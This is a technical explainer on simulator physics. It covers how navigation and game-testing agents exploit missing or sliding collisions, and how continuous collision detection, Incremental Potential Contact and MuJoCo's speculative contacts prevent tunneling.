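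A real robot stops when its bumper touches something. To see how much this mattered, Kadian and colleagues scanned a 6.5 by 10 m room with cardboard obstacles into Habitat, then ran nine trained navigation models in the real room and in the virtual copy, 810 runs in total. With the settings of a 2019 public competition, which allowed sliding, almost every model nearly always succeeded in simulation, while success on the robot varied widely. The correlation between the two success rates was 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Turning sliding off raised it to 0.844. For SPL, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of model pairs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5, out of 36.

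The researchers searched over combinations of the sliding setting and 11 levels of motor noise. The best combination had no noise, like the competition settings, so the whole improvement came from changing the sliding setting. However, they chose the combination and measured its benefit on the same nine models in the same room, so the correlation could be lower for another robot or building.

Their individual scores also allow a comparison between models that trained with sliding and models that trained without it. These are average SPL values:

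| Training | Virtual room, sliding on | Virtual room, sliding off | Real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on (3 models) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Sliding off (6 models) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

In this room, the three models that had trained with sliding did slightly better on the real robot than the other six, even though Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" on a real robot. The two groups also trained with different amounts of motor noise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. There is clearer evidence that sliding inflated scores in simulation. In a larger set of scanned buildings, switching sliding off lowered the average score of the models that had trained with it by 44%, compared with 28% for the others.

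The competition's organisers could remove this exploit with one setting. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) reports that a later navigation challenge switched sliding off, and lists four other simulators that had it on by default. Habitat kept sliding on by default. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) examined the public code of several navigation methods and found that all except FGPrompt switched sliding off. A test run confirmed that FGPrompt was trained and tested with sliding on.

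### Pillars with no collision shape

Some designers make a barrier passable on purpose and penalize the agent for crossing it. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), a simulated robot arm has to move its hand past two pillars to a goal. The pillars have no collision shape, so the hand can pass through them, but the program subtracts 0.2 from the reward at every step where the hand's position is inside a pillar. It also subtracts 0.05 at every step and adds 5 when the hand reaches the goal. Hao chose this design because policies collided in every training episode when a collision ended the episode.

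All policies trained with pillars 3 cm in radius. Most couldn't observe the pillars, but the layout was the same in every episode apart from a small drift, so a policy could learn roughly where they stood. Hao compared the basic reward with one that adds a penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar's surface. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the hand entered a pillar:

| Reward | Pillars observed? | 3 cm (as in training) | 4 cm | 5.5 cm |
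|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 6.5% | 66.7% | 90.4% |
| Basic | Yes | 13.5% | 58.2% | 83.1% |
| With distance penalty | No | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| With distance penalty | Yes | 0% | 0% | up to 1.2% |

Only the 3 cm column shows how often the policies crossed pillars of the size they trained with. A policy that can't observe the pillars follows the same path whatever their radius, so the rates on the right are high because wider pillars extend into a path that cleared the original ones. With the basic reward, that path passed only about 1 cm from the surface of the 3 cm pillars. Letting the policy observe the pillars didn't reliably reduce crossings at any size.

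The penalty for crossing a pillar is small. The hand moves up to 5 cm per step, so a straight path through the middle of a 6 cm pillar incurs one or two penalties, totaling at most 0.4. A path near the edge can incur none, because the penalty relies on a discrete test. For example, a path 2.5 cm off-centre passes through only 3.3 cm of the pillar, and by the tunneling formula, a hand at full speed would skip the test in about a third of such crossings. The program also checks only the hand, so the rest of the arm can pass through a pillar without penalty.

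Hao also raised the penalty for contact. With the penalty at 50 times its original value, crossings fell to 1.0% at the pillar size used in training, but only 18% of episodes were both successful and free of crossings when the pillars were 5.5 cm in radius. The ordinary success rate stays close to 100% even for a policy that goes through a pillar in 80% of episodes, so Hao counts an episode as a safe success only if the hand reaches the goal without entering a pillar.

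### Agents that look for missing colliders

Game studios use agents to find walls and floors that players could pass through. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at the publisher Electronic Arts deliberately left one wall in a small test level without a collision mesh. A scripted agent followed a navigation mesh, the map of walkable ground that computer-controlled characters use, and never tried the wall. A learning agent, rewarded for getting closer to its goals, learned to walk through the wall as a shortcut.

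The agent needed 88.2 million frames of training to reach 80% of the maximum reward. The team's computers processed about 30,000 actions per second, so this took about 50 minutes if a frame corresponds to one action. But the wall stood between the agent and a goal, so the reward led the agent towards the gap, whereas a missing wall in a remote corner would not have offered a shortcut.

To reach remote corners, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded novelty instead of progress. They divided a map 500 m on each side into points about 5 m apart, and paid an agent at each point

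*R* = 0.5 · (1 − *N*/500)

where *N* is the number of earlier visits by any agent. With 320 agents, training covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours. The agents found a small section of the outer wall from which the researchers had removed the collision box.

They also found a bug that nobody had planted. Agents got stuck in a gap between two objects, and the physics engine eventually threw them into the sky and out of the map. The objects were solid, and the fault was in how the engine responded to the contact. The team closed the gap, which removed the trigger but left the engine's behaviour unchanged.

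Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, combined curiosity with imitation. People first demonstrated the intended routes to four places that were hard to reach. In each training episode the agent then received a random mix of two rewards, one for copying the demonstrations and one for novelty. The researchers had planted missing collision boxes and other bugs around the map:

| Reward | Bugs found | Bugs flagged for the designer |
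|---|---|---|
| Random mix (CCPT) | 13 | 13 |
| Novelty only | 10 | 3 |
| Fixed equal mix | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 1 | 0 |

One agent reached its goal through a tiny part of a wall that had no collision box. The novelty-only agents visited more of the map than the CCPT agents but found fewer bugs, so coverage alone is a poor measure of a search. Sestini and colleagues don't say how many bugs they planted, so readers can't tell what share the 13 bugs found represent.

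Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, used a simpler method. They saved every new position an agent reached, restarted agents from promising ones and let them act at random. On a map 100 m across, this consistently found both planted bugs within 200,000 steps: a wall that agents could climb and fall off, and a solid block they could enter. On larger maps, random actions eventually covered more ground than a learned form of curiosity with the same restarts. Gordillo and colleagues had found the opposite, but they used different maps and a different form of curiosity, so it is unclear from the two studies which kind of search finds more gaps.

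An agent can also cross a wall undetected. Lu and colleagues flag positions more than 3 m from the navigation mesh. This check works well for agents that fall off the map, but it would miss an agent that walks through a locked door between two rooms, because both rooms are on the mesh. Detecting that requires recording the agent's path as well as its position.

Newer systems use language models that can interpret game states or images. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found 15 bugs in two commercial online games, four of them previously unknown, while the best earlier method found 9. *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA* (2026) pairs an exploring agent with a vision-language model that looks for objects cutting into each other. Such testers may become more important as AI also builds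 the levels. *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026) warns that a wall that lets the player through can pass the checks in current world-building systems.

### How often a one-in-a-million event happens

Suppose that an agent has a chance *p* of getting through a wall at any given step. In *N* steps the expected number of crossings is *Np*, and the chance of at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*).

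With *p* at one in a million, the chance is 63% after a million steps and 95% after three million. Training runs are usually much longer. The policy for a robot hand in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) trained for 1.5 billion steps:

| Training run | Steps | Expected one-in-a-million events |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, small map | 200,000 | 0.2 |
| Bergdahl and colleagues, missing wall | 88.2 million | 88 |
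| Kadian and colleagues, each model | 500 million | 500 |
| Robot hand | 1.5 billion | 1,500 |

At 30,000 actions per second, a one-in-a-million event happens about every 33 seconds. A one-in-a-billion event, such as three independent one-in-a-thousand conditions coinciding, would have a 78% chance of happening at least once while the robot hand trained.

The gaps that researchers plant are probably much easier to find than a bug with a one-in-a-million chance of turning up at each step. If the 200,000 steps on the small map are the total for all agents, such a bug would have turned up in only 18% of runs. Lu and colleagues ran the experiment four times and found both bugs consistently, so the chance of finding each bug was probably at least one in 100,000 per step.

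A crossing becomes an exploit only if the policy learns to repeat it. Suppose that each rewarded crossing raises the chance of another by 1%. Starting from one in a million per step, the chance doubles after about 50 million steps. The next two doublings take 25 million and 12.5 million steps, since crossings become more frequent as the agent learns. By about 100 million steps the behaviour is common. If each crossing raises the chance by only 0.1%, this takes a billion steps. A run of 500 million steps would then end before the exploit became common, even though the agent had crossed the wall hundreds of times.

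These calculations assume that the agent keeps trying the wall, but training can teach it to stay away. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (Celemin, 2025) tested this at the games company Tencent with a "ghost wall" that was visible and marked on the navigation mesh but let agents through. A trained agent that navigated well rarely touched it. When the system added random actions in places the agent had seldom visited, the agent went through the wall many more times, though the paper gives no counts.

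Training can also settle on the first exploit that yields a high reward. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at Electronic Arts trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in an ice hockey game. The weaknesses were in the goalie's behaviour, not in any collision shape, but the search problem is the same. Twenty training runs produced only two ways of scoring. The researchers then trained agents one after another and withheld the reward for any shot of the same type within 2 m of an earlier agent's. This produced many more strategies, six of which matched exploits that human testers had already found. If a studio repairs one missing wall and sees no further crossings, the game may therefore still have other gaps that the agent had no incentive to find.

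## How does continuous collision detection find the moment of impact?

Giving a wall its missing collision shape stops an agent that walks through it, but a fast object can still skip a solid wall between two time steps. Continuous collision detection catches such objects by testing the whole motion during a step. If *d*(*t*) is the distance between two shapes at time *t*, and the step lasts from 0 to *h*, the time of impact is the smallest *t* for which

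*d*(*t*) = 0, with 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *h*.

If no such *t* exists, the shapes don't touch during the step.

The equation is easy to solve for the earlier ball, with a radius of 10 mm and a speed of 3 m/s towards a wall 5 mm thick. If the ball's surface starts 20 mm from the wall, the distance after *t* milliseconds is 20 − 3*t* mm, so the ball touches the wall after 6.7 ms. At 60 steps per second, the ball moves 50 mm in a step. Its back would end up 5 mm beyond the wall, so an overlap test at the end of the step would find no contact. Other shapes are harder because their closest points change as they turn.

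### Ray casts and shape casts

The simplest method, a ray cast, draws a line from an object's old position to its new one and finds where the line first meets a surface. Catto used ray casts in the game *Tomb Raider: Legend*. They are fast and work well for circles, but the game's artists had to avoid very elongated shapes, which could still tunnel.

Suppose a stick 30 cm long flies sideways towards a post 5 mm wide that is in line with a point 10 cm from the stick's middle. Rays cast forward from the stick's middle and both ends all miss the post. The rays are certain to hit a post that narrow only if they are no more than 5 mm apart, which takes 61 rays.

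A linear shape cast moves the whole stick along a straight line without turning it. For convex shapes, this needs only one ray cast. Moving shape *A* shifts the Minkowski difference of the two shapes by the same amount, and the shapes touch when the difference reaches the origin. A program can therefore keep the difference fixed and cast a ray from the origin in the direction opposite to the motion.

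A linear cast ignores rotation, so it can miss a swinging part's collision. The 60 cm robot link from the earlier example turns around one end at 10 radians per second. In one step its centre moves 50 mm and its tip moves 100 mm, but a linear cast moves every point by 50 mm. If a 5 mm post stands 60 mm in front of the tip, the cast doesn't reach it, and at the next step the tip is past the post.

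### Conservative advancement

Conservative advancement takes rotation into account. It divides the current distance by the upper limit on closing speed from the discussion of swinging links, which adds an allowance for each body's rotation to the closing speed *u* of the two centres. The result is a time during which the shapes cannot meet:

Δ*t* = *d* / (*u* + |*ω*₁|*r*₁ + |*ω*₂|*r*₂)

The program moves both shapes forward by Δ*t*, measures the new distance with GJK, and repeats until the gap is smaller than a set tolerance or the step ends. No advance can pass the first contact, as long as the program computes the rotation accurately.

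Suppose the same link is 40 mm from a post that stands 30 cm from the pivot, level with the link's centre. The centre approaches at 3 m/s. The rotation adds 10 × 0.3 = 3 m/s, so the limit is 6 m/s. This is the speed of the tip, but the part of the link that will hit the post moves at only 3 m/s. Each advance therefore covers half of the remaining gap (treating the short arc as a straight line):

| Iteration | Time so far | Gap | Safe advance |
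|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 40 mm | 6.67 ms |
| 2 | 6.67 ms | 20 mm | 3.33 ms |
| 3 | 10.00 ms | 10 mm | 1.67 ms |
| 4 | 11.67 ms | 5 mm | 0.83 ms |
| 5 | 12.50 ms | 2.5 mm | 0.42 ms |

The true time of impact is 13.33 ms, and after nine advances the gap is below 0.1 mm. If the post stood at the tip, where the limit equals the actual speed, one advance would be enough.

Catto found many cases in which the method needed hundreds of iterations. In the worst one, a triangle rotates around a corner that stays just above the floor, until another corner swings down and hits the floor. Until that impact, the shortest distance between the triangle and the floor stays the same, so the method advances by the same small amount at each iteration.

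Suppose the limit on closing speed is 2 m/s and the second corner takes 10 ms to come down level with the first. If the first corner is 1 mm above the floor, each advance lasts 0.5 ms, so covering the 10 ms takes 20 advances. With a gap of 0.5 mm it takes 40, and with a gap of 0.1 mm it takes 200. Halving the gap doubles the number of advances, which is a problem in physics simulation because objects spend much of their time almost touching.

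### Searching from both sides

Conservative advancement is slow here because it approaches the impact from one side only. The distance between two shapes is never negative, so it gives no sign that a search has gone too far. Catto's alternative measures a signed separation instead. For a point *p*(*t*) and a plane with normal *n*(*t*) and offset *w*(*t*), it is

*s*(*t*) = *n*(*t*) · *p*(*t*) − *w*(*t*),

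which is positive in front of the plane and negative behind it. If *s* is positive at the start of the step and negative at the end, the point must have crossed the plane in between.

Bisection then finds the crossing by testing the middle of the interval and keeping the half in which the sign changes. In the triangle example, nine halvings of a 16.7 ms step locate the impact to within 0.1 mm, no matter how close to the floor the first corner started. Catto alternates bisection with the false position method, which draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve and tests the time at which that line crosses zero. The false position method is faster when the separation changes at a nearly constant rate.

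Bilateral advancement extends the idea from a point and a plane to two convex polygons:

1. GJK finds the closest features of the two polygons, for example an edge of one and a corner of the other.
2. The program extends the edge into an infinite plane that moves with its polygon. If the closest features are two corners, it uses the direction between them instead.
3. It looks at the end of the step and finds the point of the other polygon that lies deepest behind the plane. If no point is behind it, the program reports no collision.
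4. It finds the time at which that point crosses the plane, and repeats the search for the deepest point at this earlier time until none is left behind the plane.
5. It moves both polygons to the time it has found and measures the gap. If they touch, this is the time of impact. If the point crossed the plane beyond the end of the real edge, the program starts again from here with new closest features.

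Because the third step checks only the end of the interval, the method can miss a glancing collision, in which a corner rotates into the other shape and out again within one time step. Catto accepted these misses because finding them all would require examining every corner, and players never noticed them.

Most of these misses are shallow. A point at distance *r* from the pivot, turning at *ω*, can dip behind a fixed plane and return within one step only to a depth of

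*r*(1 − cos(*ωh*/2)).

If the tip of a 60 cm link turns at 10 radians per second in a simulation running at 60 steps per second, a straight line between its positions at consecutive steps misses its true arc by up to 2 mm. At 30 radians per second the gap is 19 mm, enough for the tip to cut through the edge of an obstacle. A game player wouldn't notice this error, but a policy that gains from cutting corners could repeat it.

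Catto's program also falls back on discrete detection when the search runs out of iterations or when the shapes already overlap at the start. So if a strong motor has pressed part of a robot into a thin shell, continuous detection gives that part no extra protection.

### Stopping, substepping and rewinding

Once the simulator has computed the time of impact, it can leave the object at the point of impact until the next step. This prevents tunneling and takes little computation, but the object loses the rest of its motion for that step. The ball that hits the wall after 6.7 ms would stand still for the remaining 10 ms. An object loses half a step per impact on average, so a ball that bounces ten times a second would lose about 83 ms of motion every second. Players may see this as a hitch.

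The simulator can instead move the object to the impact, compute the bounce, and simulate the rest of the step as a substep. The object then moves for the full step, but every further collision needs another search and substep. A ball that keeps half its speed at each bounce would bounce infinitely many times in a finite time, so the simulator has to cap the number of substeps. *Diablo 3* used substepping but, to save computation, checked only moving objects against fixed ones, so two pieces of flying debris could still pass through each other. Speculative contacts avoid the search for the moment of impact.

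Some simulators take a shortcut. They complete an ordinary step, and if two bodies overlap at the end, they divide the penetration depth by the closing speed and rewind the bodies by that amount of time. Since this needs an overlap at the end of the step, it does nothing about a complete miss. Dutta and Dey (2026), in *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation*, show that it also misleads optimisation. They study differentiable simulators, which compute how much an outcome would change if a control changed slightly, so that a program can improve the control step by step. For two convex shapes in the plane that don't rotate, the relative error in how the impact time responds to a control is approximately

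*ε* = |*v*| *s* sin *β* tan *β* / (*ρ*_A + *ρ*_B).

Here *v* is the relative velocity, *s* is the time between the real contact and the end of the step, *β* is the angle between the motion and the contact normal, and *ρ* is each shape's radius of curvature at the contact. The error is zero for a head-on collision. For two discs of radius 20 mm that meet at 45 degrees and 3 m/s, with a delay of 5 ms, it is about 27%.

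Dutta and Dey compared ways of finding the impact time in a task where a pinball flipper has to hit a ball to a target, using 10 ms steps. Their own method uses conservative advancement until the shapes are close, then switches to Newton's method, which uses the current slope of the gap to estimate when it will reach zero. With these exact impact times, the optimisation brought the ball within 1 mm of all 20 targets. With the usual rewind, which ignores the flipper's spin, it reached none of them, and the median miss was 7.2 cm. With a rewind that included the spin, it reached ten. Nothing tunneled in this task, so the failures came entirely from wrong times, contact points and normals.

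### Collisions between triangles

For cloth, soft bodies and detailed meshes, programs usually test the triangles themselves and assume that every vertex moves in a straight line during the step. Two triangles can then first meet only when a vertex of one reaches the face of the other or an edge of one meets an edge of the other. For a rotating object, the straight line is an approximation, and the tip of the 60 cm link strays up to 2 mm from it.

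Both tests involve four points, which lie in a single plane at the moment of contact. For a vertex and a face, this condition is

*n*(*t*) · *q*(*t*) = 0,

where *n*(*t*) is perpendicular to the moving triangle and *q*(*t*) runs from one of its corners to the vertex. Written out, it is a cubic equation in *t* with up to three solutions. The plane extends beyond the triangle, so the program must then check whether the vertex is inside the triangle at each of these times.

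Rounding makes this unreliable because the solutions are usually irrational numbers, which a computer can't store exactly. If a vertex hits the edge that two triangles share, rounding may place it just outside both, so it passes between them. When a vertex and a triangle move within the same plane, every *t* solves the equation, so the program needs a special rule.

Wang, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Benchmark and an Inclusion-Based Algorithm for Continuous Collision Detection*, measured how often existing programs go wrong. They took about 60 million vertex-face and edge-edge tests from four simulations and added some 27,000 tests that cover difficult special cases. Exact algebra software supplied the right answers, at several seconds per test. These are some of the results on the simulation data, with vertex-face tests first and edge-edge tests second:

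| Method | Missed collisions | False alarms | Average time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic equation, ordinary arithmetic | 5,184 / 2,317 | 0 / 0 | 7.5 / 0.23 µs |
| TightCCD | 0 / 0 | 95,638 / 82,277 | 0.24 / 0.23 µs |
| Bernstein sign classification | 0 / 27 | 23,015 / 4,593 | 34 / 13 µs |
| Interval method from 1992 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 71 | 116 / 216 µs |
| Their own inclusion-based method | 0 / 0 | 2 / 17 | 0.74 / 0.78 µs |

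The first method is popular in simulation software. It missed a collision in about one test in 8,000, and it must have missed a larger share of the real collisions, because many of the tests involved none. Users have to match its tolerance to the size and speed of their objects, so another setting could have given a better or worse result. Another method checks whether the number of crossings is odd or even. It can't distinguish no crossings from two, so it misses a vertex that passes through a triangle and back within one step.

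The inclusion-based method avoids the cubic equation. It describes a possible contact by three numbers between 0 and 1: the time *t*, and two coordinates *u* and *v* that locate a point on the triangle or on the two edges. For a vertex *p* and a triangle with corners *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃, the vector between the two is

*F*(*t*, *u*, *v*) = *p*(*t*) − [(1 − *u* − *v*)*v*₁(*t*) + *u* *v*₂(*t*) + *v* *v*₃(*t*)],

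and a collision is any combination for which *F* is zero. The program computes *F* at the eight extreme combinations of *t*, *u* and *v* and draws a box around the results. Every other value of *F* lies inside this box. If the box doesn't contain zero, there is no collision. Otherwise the program splits one of the three ranges in half and tests both halves, earlier times first, until the box is tiny.

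The program calculates the largest rounding error its arithmetic could have made, and if an error that size leaves it unclear whether a box contains zero, it treats the box as containing zero. It may therefore report a collision that doesn't happen, or report one slightly too early, but it can't miss one. This is also true when it reaches its limit on the number of boxes, which happened in about 0.07% of the simulation tests with a limit of only 100.

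Even an accurate test will miss a collision if the broad phase has already discarded the pair, which can happen when rounding makes a box slightly too small to cover an object's whole path. In a follow-up, *Time of Impact Dataset for Continuous Collision Detection*, Belgrod, Wang and colleagues (2021) checked 13 broad-phase programs against exact answers and found that most missed collisions. They also found missed collisions in the reference code for a 2021 version of conservative advancement for triangles, which its designers had claimed was numerically robust. The cause was probably rounding in the square roots the code uses to compute distances.

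### Incremental Potential Contact

Early simulators used the time of impact to decide how far they could safely advance the clock. *Convex Collision-Free Regions* (2026) describes a later approach that limits how far each object may move while the solver works out the new positions. The best-known method of this kind is Incremental Potential Contact. Li, Ferguson and colleagues introduced it for soft bodies in 2020, and others have since extended it to rigid bodies.

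The method treats each time step as a search for the positions with the lowest total energy. This total covers inertia, the deformation of the bodies and a barrier for every pair of surface elements that are close together. If *d* is the distance between two elements and *d̂* the distance at which they begin to repel each other, the barrier is

*b*(*d*) = −(*d* − *d̂*)² ln(*d*/*d̂*) for 0 < *d* < *d̂*, and 0 for larger distances.

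A stiffness factor, which the solver adjusts by itself, multiplies this value. With *d̂* and the factor both set to 1, the barrier behaves like this:

| Distance | Barrier energy | Repelling force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 107 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,012 |

Both grow without limit as the gap closes, so no finite force can press two surfaces together completely. The barrier alone isn't enough, though. The solver finds the minimum in a series of jumps, and a jump could carry a vertex from one side of a thin wall to the other, where the distance is positive again and the energy is low. The solver would then have tunneled in the middle of a time step. To prevent this, it runs continuous collision detection on every jump:

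1. It computes the direction in which all vertices should move to lower the energy.
2. It finds the first collision along that direction and shortens the move so that it ends before the collision.
3. It halves the move until the total energy actually falls.
4. It repeats the process until the proposed moves are very small.

The move has to end a little before the collision. If it ended exactly at contact, the next search would return a time of impact of zero and the solver would be stuck.

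In one test, Li and colleagues fired a soft ball 10 cm across at a board 2 cm thick, with 20 ms steps. At 1,000 m/s the ball travels 20 m per step, so a plain overlap test would miss the board 99.4% of the time. With their method, the ball bounced off at this speed, as it did at 10 and 100 m/s. They also simulated a chain of five soft links using the finite-element solver in the effects software Houdini. Links passed through each other even at steps of about 1 ms, whereas their method kept a similar chain intact at 40 ms.

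The method guarantees that no surfaces intersect at any point in the simulation, whatever the speed, stiffness or length of the time step, as long as two conditions hold. First, the objects must start with some space between them, because the barrier is undefined for surfaces that touch or cross. The 650 LIBERO starting states with objects inside the floor or table would all be invalid. Second, the continuous test must never miss a collision. Wang and colleagues show that after a missed collision, the surfaces stick together unnaturally and the simulation eventually fails.

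The original program didn't fully meet the second condition because its continuous test used ordinary rounded arithmetic. Li and colleagues therefore rechecked three of their hardest scenes with exact fractions, which made the test about 30 times slower, and found no intersections. This is good evidence for those scenes, but an agent that searches for errors over billions of steps is a tougher test.

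The guarantee also covers only geometry. Users can save time by computing motion less accurately, and surfaces still won't cross, but objects may move less realistically. Friction has no guarantee of its own. The solver computes it from slightly outdated contact forces, which Li and colleagues updated only once per step in scenes with large deformations. A simulated gripper could therefore hold an object too firmly or too loosely even if the two never overlap.

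The drawback is computing time. Li and colleagues' smallest listed example, an arch of stiff blocks with 216 vertices, took 0.05 seconds to compute each 0.01-second step, five times slower than real time. A twisted mat with 45,000 vertices took almost 13 minutes per step. Longer steps help up to a point. Six seconds of twisting rods took 862 seconds to compute with 2 ms steps, 44 seconds with 100 ms steps, and 156 seconds with two-second steps.

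### Faster versions on graphics processors

In *Robust and Efficient Penetration-Free Elastodynamics without Barriers*, Zheng, Luo and Li (2025) trace the slowness to two causes. First, the barrier is so steep near contact that the equations mix very large and very small numbers, and standard solvers need many iterations to solve them. Second, the method suffers from time-of-impact locking. The first collision anywhere in the scene shortens the move for every object, so one pair about to touch can hold back a thousand others. Each new move may then reveal only one or a few further contacts.

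Their method drops the barrier but keeps the continuous test. The solver works with a trial state in which objects may overlap. It collects the collisions on the way to that state, filters out redundant ones, and strengthens the push at each contact until the overlap disappears. A second, collision-free state moves towards the trial state only as far as the continuous test allows. This second state becomes the result of the time step.

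On scenes with many contacts, this method ran up to 103 times faster than GIPC, a 2024 version of Incremental Potential Contact for graphics processors. Part of the gain comes from a rule that ends the search sooner, which also speeds up the older method. Five soft balls under extreme compression, with up to 1.45 million contacts, took 5.4 seconds per frame on one graphics card. A bowl of 25 noodles took 0.33 seconds for each 0.02-second step, which is about 16 times slower than real time and too slow for most robot learning.

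Other researchers keep the barrier and change other parts of the method. *JGS2* (2025) splits the search for the lowest energy into many small problems that a graphics processor can solve in parallel. *An Efficient Multilevel Preconditioned Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Method for Incremental Potential Contact* (2026) allows longer moves by considering how two vertices move relative to each other. An older limit added the lengths of their separate movements, so it restricted two parts moving side by side even though the gap between them wasn't closing.

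The barrier function has also changed. On a fine mesh, neighbouring triangles of the same surface can be closer than *d̂* and repel each other even though nothing has collided. When Zheng and colleagues dropped a ball with 50,000 vertices, the original barrier produced so many false contacts that the ball deformed badly or the program ran out of memory. According to *Simulation Methods for Multiphysics Phenomena in Visual Computing* (2026), a 2025 replacement called the Geometric Contact Potential removes these forces for objects at rest. *IsaacIPC* (2026), which brings a barrier method to simulations of robots that handle objects, uses the original function but can also use the new one.

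Running the continuous test faster on a graphics processor doesn't make it more reliable. Zheng and colleagues use the 2021 form of conservative advancement, whose reference code missed collisions in Belgrod and colleagues' tests. They report no penetration in their scenes, even when a soft pig hits a thin plate at 100 m/s, but they don't compare their collision tests with exact answers. The 2026 conjugate gradient method uses a safer test. It finds the impact by bisection and returns the early end of the final interval instead of its best estimate, so that a rounding error shortens the move instead of letting the object cross the surface.

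## What protection do the simulators used for robot learning offer?

Methods that prevent every intersection are still too slow for most robot training, so MuJoCo, Newton and PhysX offer speculative contacts instead. The simulator adds these contacts before two objects touch, so the solver can slow the objects just enough that they can't pass through each other before the step ends.

### How a speculative contact stops a ball

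If two surfaces are a distance *d* apart and the step lasts *h*, the solver limits their approach speed to

*v* ≤ *d*/*h*.

Suppose the earlier ball is flying at 3 m/s and is 20 mm from the wall. For a step of 1/60 s, the solver limits its approach speed to 1.2 m/s, removing the other 1.8 m/s. The ball moves 20 mm and ends the step exactly on the surface. If the wall were 60 mm away, the limit would be 3.6 m/s, so the contact would have no effect.

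This also prevents the shallow overlaps that discrete detection produces at every impact. A reply in *Disabling Speculative Contacts for less robust but more accurate collision detection?*, a thread on the Unity game engine's forum, gives the example of a ball dropped on a floor. The ball should land precisely on the surface with speculative contacts, but has to sink in first without them.

Unity offers both speculative continuous collision detection (CCD) and sweep-based CCD, which uses a linear shape cast called a sweep. Unity's *Sweep-based CCD* describes sweeps as the most accurate and most demanding mode, but they ignore rotation. Unity's *Speculative CCD* describes a method that takes less computation and also covers rotation. When a robot arm swings, speculative CCD can therefore catch collisions that sweeps miss.

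### Collisions with nothing there

A simple speculative contact can push an object away from empty space. According to a reply in *Speculative contacts... Is it like continuous collision detection?*, Unity Physics builds its contacts from the closest points at the start of the step, although the bodies may not collide there. The contact acts like an infinite plane through the closest point, so it extends past the edge of the real object.

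Suppose the same ball, with a radius of 10 mm, flies level towards a table at 3 m/s and should clear the top by 5 mm. At the start of a step, its centre is 20 mm short of the table's edge and 15 mm above it. The edge is the closest part of the table, 25 mm from the ball's centre, so the gap is 15 mm. The ball approaches the edge at 2.4 m/s, but the limit is 0.9 m/s, so the solver removes the difference by pushing the ball backwards and upwards. The ball never touches the table, but it continues at 1.8 m/s forwards and 0.9 m/s upwards, enough to rise another 4 cm.

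The push doesn't add energy, since the ball's total speed falls from 3 to 2 m/s. But it turns forward motion into height, so a policy rewarded for height could learn to skim past edges. The opposite error also occurs when a body turns during the step, hits the obstacle at a point for which the solver has no contact, and sinks into it.

### Lost bounce and early sensors

A perfectly bouncy ball should leave the wall at 3 m/s. If the simulator computes the bounce from the ball's speed on arrival, the ball leaves at no more than 1.2 m/s. On a floor, it would rebound to at most 7 cm instead of 46 cm.

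The loss depends on where the ball is at the last step before impact. If its starting distance is random, the share of speed it keeps is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On average it keeps half its speed and a third of its energy. A shorter step doesn't change these averages as long as the speculative contact still acts, because the distance left to the wall shrinks in proportion to the movement per step. An engine can avoid the loss by storing the original approach speed and using it for the bounce. The effect would be serious in robot table tennis, where the policy has to predict how fast the ball comes off the table.

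Speculative contacts can also make a sensor report a touch too early. According to MuJoCo's documentation, contact and touch sensors can trigger one step early with its speculative option. At 60 steps per second, an object moving at 3 m/s may still be up to 50 mm away when the sensor triggers. The game physics engine Jolt Physics stopped using speculative contacts for its sensors, which had reported contacts before the engine detected an actual one. A training reward for touching an object could also be triggered too early, or by a near miss if the simulator also produces false collisions. Checking the true distance between the surfaces before giving the reward would prevent this.

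### MuJoCo's speculative option

By December 2026, MuJoCo's manual described a flag named "speculative". MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) does not list it for versions 3.7.0 to 3.11.0, released between 14 April and 27 July, so it was probably added in a later version. The manual refers to enabling the flag, which implies that it is off by default. Most existing MuJoCo policies were therefore probably trained without it.

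With the flag on, MuJoCo adds four operations to a step:

1. The broad phase widens the box around each fast shape to cover the shape's motion during the step. MuJoCo also widens the bounding spheres it uses to discard distant pairs.
2. Conservative advancement, which never moves two shapes past their first contact, finds the time of impact *t* as a fraction of the step.
3. A ray cast between the closest points at the start of the step checks whether something else is in the way. If so, MuJoCo rejects the contact.
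4. The solver removes the fraction 1 − *t* of the approach speed, so that the shapes just touch when the step ends.

The ball would move 50 mm in the step and has 20 mm to go, so *t* is 0.4. The solver removes 60% of its speed, leaving 1.2 m/s, as in the simple version. But the ball that clears the table has no time of impact, so MuJoCo wouldn't create the false contact at the edge. The ray cast handles objects hidden behind others. If the ball flies at two thin boards, one behind the other, it could reach both within the step, but only the front one should stop it.

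MuJoCo gets the right amount of braking by changing the distance in the contact record. With the damping and stiffness used earlier, its damped-spring rule would give a deceleration of 250 m/s² at the true distance of 20 mm. Over a full step, that would send the ball back at about 1.2 m/s before it reached the wall. The ball needs to lose only 1.8 m/s, which takes 108 m/s². The rule gives that deceleration at 77 mm, so MuJoCo would have to store that distance instead (ignoring the blending with the unobstructed motion). A script that reads the contact list to measure clearance would then get almost four times the real value.

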